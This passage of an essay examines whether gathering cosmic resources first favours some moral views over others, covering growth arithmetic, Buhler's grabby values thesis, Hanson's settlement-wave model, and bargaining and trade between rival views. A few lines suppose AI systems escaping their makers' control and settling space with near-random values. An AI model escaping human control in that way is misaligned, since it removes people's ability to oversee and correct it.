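The gap stops widening once there is nothing left to acquire. Suppose the two groups begin with one unit each and there are 1,000 units in total. If they grow at 3% and 2.5% a year, they will have claimed everything after about 224 years, and the faster group will hold about three times as much as the slower one. With a million units, this takes about 464 years, and the faster group ends up with between nine and ten times as much. The faster group's final advantage is therefore larger when there is more to acquire.

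This limit holds only if both groups keep what they have claimed. If the faster group can buy out or conquer the slower one, the contest continues after the frontier closes. An early agreement could prevent that. After 20 years the faster group is only 10% ahead, so a settlement then could leave each side with close to half, as long as both honoured it for centuries afterwards.

### The Grabby Values Selection Thesis

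These calculations assume that values stay fixed while holdings change. By contrast, Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, part of a 2023 series of posts called *What values will control the Future?*, argues that some values are more conducive to expansion than others and, all else equal, should therefore be more common among the civilisations and AI systems that control the most resources. For example, agents who value spreading for its own sake will probably settle more of space than agents who dislike directly causing pollution there.

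Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Within a civilisation, the people or AI systems whose values best suit survival, copying and expansion gradually come to control more than the others. This stops if the civilisation fixes its values before the expansionists get ahead. Otherwise, Buhler expects selection within civilisations to matter far more than selection between them, because there is much more opportunity for it. He also expects advanced AI to speed it up. Here he cites the economist Robin Hanson, who has called the present a "dream time" in which many people have the unusual luxury of valuing and believing almost anything.

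Buhler thinks the thesis supports the further claim that the most powerful civilisations will not care much about suffering. Concern for suffering slows expansion if it makes people reject some of the quickest methods. A reader of the post described an extreme case where a civilisation can complete its technological development only by running computer processes that suffer. In that case, civilisations that refuse to run them will fall under the control of civilisations that don't mind the suffering, or that accept it in order to claim resources first. But the same reader pointed out that there may be many routes to technological completion. If one without suffering is equally quick, people who care about suffering can take it without losing anything.

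Buhler himself gives a good reason to think that selection may be weak. According to what he calls the convergent preemptive colonization argument, agents who don't value expansion can still expand first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue what they do value later. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that agents who want many people to lead rich, happy lives would be nearly as expansionist as agents who want only to expand.

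This is the acquire-first strategy on an interstellar scale, and it suits some views much better than others. People who want happy descendants can send ships at full speed with instructions for what to build on arrival, since the instructions weigh almost nothing. People who want most planets left wild can race to claim them and then keep others out, though building the ships uses up material. A villager who thinks it wrong to take more than enough has no such option, because she objects to the race itself. So competition may have little effect on people's ultimate purposes but still disadvantage those who limit how they pursue them.

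Several readers still doubted that selection would be strong. One thought it was very weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them, because strong selection requires many different agents competing over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence or multiplying. To this reader, the people now competing to control advanced AI seemed only somewhat more grasping than average, and a government could take over all the projects and reverse the trend. Buhler answered that the selection he has in mind has barely begun, since nobody is racing to settle space yet.

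To show how it might work, he imagined "pure grabbers" and "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if they can do so safely. If the two groups race separately, the pure grabbers should win, all else equal. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer, they slow it down, so the project gradually sheds them. Those who remain either come to share its goals or stop pressing hard for safety.

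Another reader thought the outcome depended on propulsion. If very efficient engines let even mildly expansionist civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light, extreme ones could go hardly any faster, so their stronger drive to expand would gain them little. Will Aldred suggested that AI systems that escape their makers' control may have values much closer to random than those shaped by evolution, which would undo some of the earlier selection. In that case competition would not reliably favour expansionist human values over restrained ones, because humans with either kind of values would no longer be in control.

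### Hanson's model of a settlement wave

Buhler presents his thesis as a generalisation of an idea from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which models how settlers would behave far from the origin of an expanding wave. Craft that Hanson calls seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies, and send out more seeds. Let R be the resources a colony has gathered, after paying for a launch site, and C the cost of each seed. If A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the number of seeds that the colony can expect to deliver is

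G = R/(C × A)

If colonies at the front of the wave could each deliver more than one seed, some could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, still keep up their numbers, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. This can continue until G, the average number of seeds per colony that found new colonies, falls to 1. At a stable front, each colony therefore sends out many seeds, but on average only one succeeds. For example, a colony able to launch a million seeds sends them on journeys that only one in a million survives.

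Settlers at the front also devote enormous resources to making their seeds durable. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey through constant danger, halving the danger per unit of distance raises survival to one in a million. The settlers would therefore accept seeds that each take up to a million times as many resources to build.

This process does not reward people for enjoying what they have gathered. Hanson concludes that settlers at the leading edge would come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. Those who fell behind, if they kept their ancestors' preferences, would hurry to catch up rather than stay to build lasting societies. He compares the wave of settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* similarly concludes that settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate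 become outnumbered.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first, and that technology stays the same. It also requires that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the wave lasts long enough for selection to work. Hanson acknowledges that other assumptions would also be reasonable, and that his analysis hardly considers slower waves of settlers with different preferences.

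Slower settlers matter a great deal for a restrained view. A second wave could live on resources the first had no time to use, such as those that yield well but slowly. If it started from the same place at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. That is far more room than the table above might suggest, because the volume each wave covers grows with the cube of distance, not exponentially.

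In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a mailing-list exchange from before the paper appeared, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. *Space races* questions whether settlement would take many generations. Settlers in Hanson's model make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. If they make very long journeys instead, they can reach everything in a few generations, and competition may lead to different strategies.

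### Selection could also favour restraint

Buhler's thesis and Hanson's model are theoretical, since no one has seen a civilisation settle the stars, let alone compared the fates of greedy and restrained ones. Hanson offered his model partly to explain why space looks unused. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter around each star intercepts less than 1% of its light. That result is consistent with a wave of settlement that passed through long ago and left the slow-burning resources behind, but it is equally consistent with no wave at all. The model predicts that a wall of recent settlement should be visible at some distance, but Hanson said no one had yet looked carefully enough to confirm or refute this.

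Some astronomers whom Hanson quotes expected selection to favour restraint instead. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the distances between stars limit growth, and that only civilisations which replace material growth with non-material goals survive those limits. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that violent, territorial civilisations don't last long once they invent apocalyptic weapons, so only those least inclined to conquer the galaxy live long enough to settle much of it.

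A small risk of self-destruction can outweigh faster growth. Suppose one group grows at 3% a year but runs a 0.6% risk each year of destroying itself, while another grows at 2.5% and runs no such risk. After 500 years, the faster group has about a 5% chance of still existing. If it survives, it is about 11 times as rich as the slower group, but given the chance that it doesn't, its expected holdings are only a little over half the slower group's.

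Hanson regarded these as astronomers' intuitive theories of society, and they do require selection to be very thorough, because a single surviving aggressive civilisation can fill the space that peaceful ones have left empty. Sagan and Newman recognised this difficulty and wrote that the peaceful adaptation must apply with very high precision to every state and every individual. Their argument still shows that competition does not always reward the most acquisitive, since a coalition that expands by provoking its neighbours may not survive long enough for its higher growth rate to have much effect.

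Much also depends on whether a central authority can limit competition. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that our descendants might be rapacious or seek minimal disturbance, and that the mix would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. When Robert Bradbury proposed that advanced life would naturally lose the desire to expand, Hanson (2003) replied that Bradbury was projecting his own desires onto others. He thought nobody could take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* reports Bostrom's similar suggestion that only a "singleton", a unified agent or governing structure, could stop hyper-optimised competitors from replacing human values such as fun, leisure and relationships.

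A singleton could let people live modestly without being outcompeted, but creating one requires more power than any single expander needs. People who care about restraint would have to trust whoever gathered that power to use it to limit everyone's resource acquisition, including their own.

### Refusing also takes a side

So far the argument has counted against the acquire-first strategy, because even if everyone follows it, people with fewer limits gain relative to the rest. But by the same calculations, if the villager and everyone like her decline to gather resources, most of what they leave goes to people who don't share their reluctance. Refusal therefore favours the least scrupulous party, especially when the resources are valuable.

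Even if no human rival exists, someone who wants the stars left alone can't assume that keeping humans at home will achieve that. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that space might instead be settled by another species that evolved on Earth, by extraterrestrials, or by an AI that humans built and lost control of, and that these might make worse use of it than humans would.

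The villager never called refusal neutral, and she can accept that living by her belief will reduce its influence. A pacifist is in much the same position when an army approaches. The argument is stronger against a member who is unsure whether restraint matters and wants to protect its prospects in case it does. If that member holds back while others don't, the people who end up deciding may not care about restraint.

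The argument also needs an actual competitor, and every group can point to another. Suppose that two groups would each rather see the basin wild, which they value at 10. If both rush to develop it, each gets 4. If only one does, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. With a probability p that the other group will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and rushing in is worth

7p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3p

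so a group should hold back only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Two groups that each put the chance at 50% will both develop a basin that neither wanted developed. Had they simply talked, they might have kept it. If one group prefers to develop the basin whatever the other does, talking will not be enough.

A rival's approach also does not make every means permissible. If a rival is coming to evict the herders, the coalition could help them keep the rival out instead of evicting the herders first.

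### Matching rivals, defending a share, or setting limits

The most direct response is to match the rival's growth. In the example above, the slower group would have to stop spending a sixth of its earnings on festivals and clinics for as long as its rival did the same. This would preserve its share of resources, but after 500 years those resources would belong to people whose families had gone without festivals for about twenty generations and who might see no reason to bring them back. The group would also have to match any later increase in the rival's growth, for example to 4%.

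A restrained group that only wants to protect what it has can often manage with fewer resources than an expanding rival. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win. If the two start equal and the attacker grows at 3% a year while the defender grows at 2.5%, the defender stays safe for about 226 years. If the defender then matches the 3% rate by spending less on other things, the ratio between them stops rising. Defence therefore leaves much more room for ordinary life than a race for the largest share, though it does not protect places outside the defended border. The calculation also depends on how easy defence is, and a weapon that let a small force destroy a large one would invalidate it.

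Christiano's point that a majority can stop a minority without copying it suggests a third response. Suppose people with restrained views hold 90% of all resources and grow at 2.5% a year, while an expanding minority holds 10% and grows at 3%. The minority takes about 450 years to catch up. During most of that time the majority could limit expansion, for example by banning claims on new planets, without expanding as fast itself. It should act early, because a limit is much easier to enforce on a minority that holds a tenth of all resources than on one that holds nearly half.

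A limit on expansion has moral drawbacks. Someone must watch for violations and punish them, perhaps by force. If the minority takes only what nobody owns and harms no one, the majority may be acting on what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference. The case for a limit is strongest when expansion threatens other people, or when nobody could reverse it. Even then, a limit favours restrained views over expansionist ones, just as having no limit favours expansionist ones. But it can let people keep their scruples without losing influence to people who lack them.

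It also greatly reduces the loss from waiting. Christiano observed, as Bostrom had, that decades of delay lose little on astronomical timescales, but this is the loss when everyone pauses. If one of two equal groups stops growing for 50 years while the other grows at 3% a year, the other becomes 4.4 times as large, and the group that paused falls from half of the total to about 19%.

The coalition therefore loses little by arguing about the basin for decades if its rival also agrees to wait, but it loses a lot if it waits alone. A rival that expects to win the race has little reason to accept a pause unless the coalition can stop it or offer it something in return.

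## Dividing and trading resources between moral views

The coalition can offer its rivals a share of the resources. If people with different moral views want different things, dividing or trading the resources might make acquisition acceptable to all of them. Those who give this reply concede that gathering resources helps some views more than others, and they propose compensating people whose views benefit less.

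### One home region and 999 others

Suppose people can reach 1,000 regions of equal size, and the holders of two moral views compete for them. On the local view, 99% of the possible value comes from the home region, where its holders live, and 1% comes from the other 999. On the linear view, every region has equal value. If the two sides fight for everything at even odds, the expected value is 0.5 of the maximum on each view. If they agree to give the home region to the local side and the rest to the linear side, the outcome is worth 0.99 of the maximum on the local view and 0.999 on the linear view.

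Both sides should also prefer the agreement when their odds of winning are very uneven. Holders of the local view should prefer it unless their chance of winning everything is above 99%, and holders of the linear view unless theirs is above 99.9%.

A single person who is unsure which view is right can use the same division. The answer in the earlier mining example depended on an exchange rate between happy lives and village life, but here the exchange rate hardly matters. If she gives each view a 50% chance, and complete success for the linear view is worth k times as much as complete success for the local view, this division is best for any k between about 0.01 and 990.

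A proposal called "stratified utopia" extends the idea to the whole reachable universe. The Earth and its surroundings would be devoted to ordinary concerns, such as raising children and being admired by friends, and distant galaxies to more exotic aims, such as creating as much welfare as physics allows. The layers in between would range from a world like today's without extreme poverty or factory farming, through worlds of very long lives and redesigned bodies, to regions full of minds unlike any human mind. The inner layers would take up a tiny part of the volume, but the people who want them care little about how much space they get.

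For this to happen, resources have to go to the people whose moral views place the most value on them, and people with each of the two kinds of view need some power when the resources are divided. The two groups must also continue to want different things, and the division must last. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be about 6%.

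Dividing regions between views also does not settle how to treat the people who live in them. A child in the innermost layer might die of a disease that people two layers out can cure. Letting everyone move outwards would be fairer to the child, but if enough young people leave, their village loses the way of life the division was meant to protect.

### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Rival views can sometimes share one place. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wildlife habitats to end that suffering. In his scenario, whichever side builds the first artificial general intelligence will control the future. Each side scores total victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so at even odds each side's expected score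 is 50.

The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and perhaps add lifelike robots or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik estimates that each side would value this at about 60. Both gain because each gives up what it cares about least.

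To show how power affects the terms, he assumes that the best available compromises lie on the curve

E = 100 − W²/100

where E is the ecologists' score and W the welfarists'. He then applies a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the compromise that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they could expect from fighting. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. The rule maximises (E − 80) × (W − 20), which gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. At even odds, the same curve gives them about 63 and 61.

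The weaker side gains 14 points and the stronger side 8, so both have a reason to accept the bargain. But the welfarists' score falls from about 61 to 34 only because they have become less likely to win, not because their view has less merit. Tomasik accepts that such bargains follow the principle "might makes right" and sees no way around it. Because they reward threat advantage, Rawls refused to call them just. They also give people a reason to gather power before negotiating, and those who decline to do so get worse terms for their view.

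The wild animals take no part in the negotiation. Under the compromise, 40% of those that suffer go on suffering, and the number spared depends on how powerful their human advocates are.

### When several views want everything

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a division much like the one in the example. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their own kind of utopia, while total utilitarians take the other reachable galaxies. MacAskill's summary of the essay gives a similar case in which environmentalists keep the Earth. Groups could also trade because they value different natural resources or differ in their attitudes to risk or in how long they are willing to wait. Advanced AI might make bargaining very easy and contracts easy to enforce.

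Trade becomes much less promising when the proponents of several views value resources linearly and don't care when they receive them. Suppose the proponents of two such views hold 500 regions each, and neither group values what the other builds. Any region one group gains is a region the other loses, so no exchange of regions can benefit both.

People with different moral views might still find a use for the regions that satisfies both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who want bliss and people who want wisdom could create a society with plenty of each. If this "hybrid good" achieved 80% of what either view could get from a region, filling all 1,000 regions with it would give each view 80% of the value it could get from all of them, compared with 50% if they split the regions equally. If it achieved only 40%, both would do better by keeping their own halves. Good mixtures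 are hard to find because each view's best use of a region is probably very specific. Similar views may even have more trouble than dissimilar ones. For example, worshippers of two different gods may want the same temples, and neither group will accept a service that honours both.

Wealth makes this problem more common, because people tend to satisfy first the wants that level off quickly. What remains may be a wish to collect galaxies or to have larger monuments than a rival. In the 1,000-region example, holders of the local view would at first give up all 999 distant regions to be sure of their home. Once their home is secure, all they still want is more of the distant regions, so they have no reason to give any up. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a bargain struck today might satisfy, with few resources, people who will be much harder to satisfy after they become very rich. This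 is a problem for a coalition that plans to acquire resources first and divide them later.

Linear views can still gain a great deal if they share a minor goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who own a galaxy each. Everyone values a galaxy devoted to their own private project at 1,000, and a galaxy devoted to a good they all share at 1. Acting alone, each person builds the private project and gets 1,000. If they all build the shared good instead, each person gets 1,000,000, because a million galaxies are devoted to it. By comparison, according to the essay, two linear views that settle on a hybrid good can at most double their value.

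But each owner would gain even more by letting everyone else pay for the shared good. Voluntary contracts may not solve this, so the essay favours a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for, with power spread widely among them. Such a government also taxes people who do not value the good. If the shared good is a galaxy full of new civilisations, someone who wants galaxies left alone has to help pay for it.

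### A view that wants distant regions untouched

A third view, the wilderness view, values only how many of the 999 distant regions stay untouched. It gets nothing from the agreement that gave the first two views nearly everything.

The local view remains easy to satisfy. The other two conflict directly, since each distant region left alone adds 1/999 to the wilderness view's score and subtracts 1/1,000 from the linear view's. Dividing these regions equally gives each of the two views a score of about 0.5, which is also its expected score if a single coin toss decides the use of all of them.

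Compromise is easier if holders of the wilderness view care about some places more than others. Suppose that 100 of the distant regions contain 90% of what they want to protect. Reserving those 100 scores 0.9 on the wilderness view and still scores 0.899 on the linear view. The proposal to develop only one-eighth of the Solar System is a similar but stricter compromise. But if holders of the wilderness view believe that a single settled galaxy spoils the rest, as one billboard might spoil a valley, any division that allows settlement away from home gives them nothing.

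Someone with a linear view may complain that this is a meddling preference of the kind Carlsmith described. Whether the complaint is fair depends on who owns the regions. If people with the linear view already own a region, neighbours who want it left alone are trying to control what the owners do with their property. If nobody owns it, those neighbours are only denying that anyone should take it. The charge of meddling therefore cannot settle how to divide the regions initially, because it is fair only if they have already been divided.

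Some meddling preferences also deserve to be taken seriously. Suppose holders of the linear view run their 666 regions with machines that suffer, and the other 333 regions belong to people who want to prevent suffering wherever it happens. Keeping their own regions peaceful doesn't satisfy this second group. Tomasik compares such suffering to pollution and suggests that the people who object to it could compensate the others for using gentler methods. If gentler methods would cut every region's output by 10%, the holders of the linear view would need at least 74 more regions to make up for the loss, since 90% of 740 is 666. Both sides would gain if the second group gave them 75.

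This is an improvement for someone who cares only about the amount of suffering. It is much less attractive to someone who believes the machines have a right not to be made to suffer, because on that view the 75 regions are a ransom. The deal also fails if the objectors have nothing to offer in return. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value in exchange. The herders might refuse any sum for the basin but agree to move their summer route if the coalition promised never to dam the river.

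Paying people to stop doing harm can also encourage threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. People who refuse to make such threats can lose most of what they own to people who do, even if no threat is carried out. On views that give great weight to bad outcomes, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

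Bargaining needs some rules that no one can trade away, such as bans on torture and extortion. Any such rule favours some views over others, and a majority may ban things merely because it doesn't value them. MacAskill observes that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider among the best goods money can buy. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources could see a ban on settling distant galaxies the same way. There is still a good case for banning torture, but it rests on the claim that torture is wrong, not on neutrality between views.

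### Who makes the first claim

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill warns that countries or companies will probably divide space by a rule of "seizers keepers", where whoever takes resources first keeps them indefinitely. He thinks this is very unlikely to be the best rule and could lose almost all of the future's potential value. A small group that took resources within the Solar System could also become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

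He raises alternatives as open questions and says he has no good answers. Space could be divided equally among all people, but then someone must decide whether future generations and digital people count, and what to do about people who don't want distant stars. Some star systems could become nature reserves. Individuals could own some resources while the public governed others, and owners could face limits, for example on creating beings that suffer terribly. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* proposes the more immediate step of promoting an interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty under which such grabs are clearly illegal.

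The table shows how the three views would fare under some of these rules before any trade, assuming that holders of the linear view expand fastest.

| Rule | Local view | Linear view | Wilderness view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever claims a region first keeps it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even lottery for everything | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A third of the regions each, with home going to the local view | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
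| Home for the local view, and half of the rest as reserves | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Local and linear views outvote the wilderness view | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |

Every view does at least as well under the fourth rule as under the lottery or the equal division. But the rule gives each view equal weight regardless of how many people hold it, so a few people could reserve half the universe by inventing a new view.

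Giving each person an equal share avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose that 90% of people hold the local view, 9% the linear view and 1% the wilderness view. Holders of the local view then receive the home region and 899 others. Those 899 regions together add less than 0.01 to their score, so they will gladly sell them. Holders of the linear view can pay with goods from the 90 regions they have developed. Holders of the wilderness view have left their 10 regions alone, so those regions produce nothing. An equal start followed by free trade therefore gives most of the regions to holders of the linear view, unless people who want them untouched have some other source of income.

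### Does trade correct first claims?

Goldstein and Salib are much less worried about who claims space first. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, even one with advanced AI and settlements across many galaxies. They think clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of property rights tend to work best, even if people acquire them by claiming them first. Common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to good use. Dividing resources into tiny shares makes it expensive to assemble enough for a large project, and lets any single owner block it.

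They also argue that initial holdings need not last, because people trade. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent substitutes. Over time, resources go to their "highest-value users", regardless of who held them first.

Trade can correct some very lopsided holdings. Suppose the linear view's holders own the home region and 997 others, and the local view's holders own only two distant regions, which they offer in exchange for their home. The linear view's holders gain one region overall, and value on the local view rises from almost nothing to 0.99. But if the local view's holders own nothing, they have nothing to offer, however much their home matters to them. Even a buyer with 200 regions may have to give up all of them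 if the seller knows how badly they want their home.

The "highest-value user" of a resource can depend on who has the first claim to it, because a market measures value by what people will pay or accept. The herders would pay at most $400,000 to keep the basin, but would want perhaps $10 million to leave it. Suppose a small mine there is worth $3 million to the coalition. If the coalition has the first claim, the herders cannot outbid it, and the basin becomes a mine. If the herders have the first claim, the coalition cannot meet their price, and the basin stays a pasture. This is true even if bargaining costs nothing, and both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense, since no further sale would benefit both sides.

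Goldstein and Salib acknowledge the related problem that wealth and welfare can diverge, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and they support taxing the rich to help the poor. Under one of the theorems they rely on, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome from a suitable starting distribution, but somebody still has to arrange that distribution. Their Standard Oil example also depends partly on politics, since they mention that the government broke up the company.

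Redistribution would greatly help holders of the local view, because they want one region and could buy it with a modest grant. It would help holders of the wilderness view less, since they would have to keep outbidding expanders, whose income would grow with every region they developed. A villager who thinks it wrong to have more than enough might refuse the grant. Transfers go to people, not views, so a view with few holders would still have few resources behind it.

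The point about substitutes is also weaker here. People can replace oil with another fuel, but they can't invent a substitute for a particular harbour. A later buyer also can't return a region to its untouched state once its first owner has dismantled it. Trade corrects first claims best when owners have not yet converted the regions they claimed.

Goldstein and Salib have a better answer to the worry about linear views. They object that Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the total amount of resources as fixed, whereas specialisation and invention can increase what people get from them. One civilisation might develop faster engines while another works on turning matter into computers. If sharing these advances raises the output of every region by 20%, two linear views with 500 regions each both gain 20%, even though no region changes hands. This is correct, and it shows that linear views can have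 plenty to trade. But growth benefits everyone only if nobody objects to how it is achieved, and sharing faster engines may leave the wilderness view worse off because it brings more regions within the expanders' reach.

It is also hard to combine with the long reflection. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 350 times as large in 200 years, so Goldstein and Salib argue that a society could not spend two centuries preparing for radical change unless it first blocked even modest growth. They suspect that this would require illiberal measures, perhaps including bans on settling space. If they are right, a society that lets people claim and trade the stars now gives up the chance to decide first how the stars should be used.

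### Dividing before anyone expands

Tomasik thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before anyone sends out settlers. The Virgo Supercluster is about 110 million light-years across, so representatives from its edges would need 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. Nobody could easily check that settlers in a distant galaxy were keeping their promises. To reduce the temptation to cheat, everyone could agree on a single package of instructions that all settlers carry, so that no group gains by settling more than its share.

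An early division also takes fewer resources to satisfy both views, because holders of the local view will accept one region while they still fear losing it, and untouched regions are still available for holders of the wilderness view. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise recommend giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easily satisfied, since this might achieve nearly everything their holders want while taking very little from holders of other views.

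But a division made before reflection can include only views people already hold. If reflection later produces a better view, every region will already have an owner. The parties could hold back 100 of the 1,000 regions for views nobody has thought of yet, and the linear view would lose at most 0.1. Someone would then have to guard those regions, perhaps for thousands of years, and resist the temptation to decide that their own view was the best new one.
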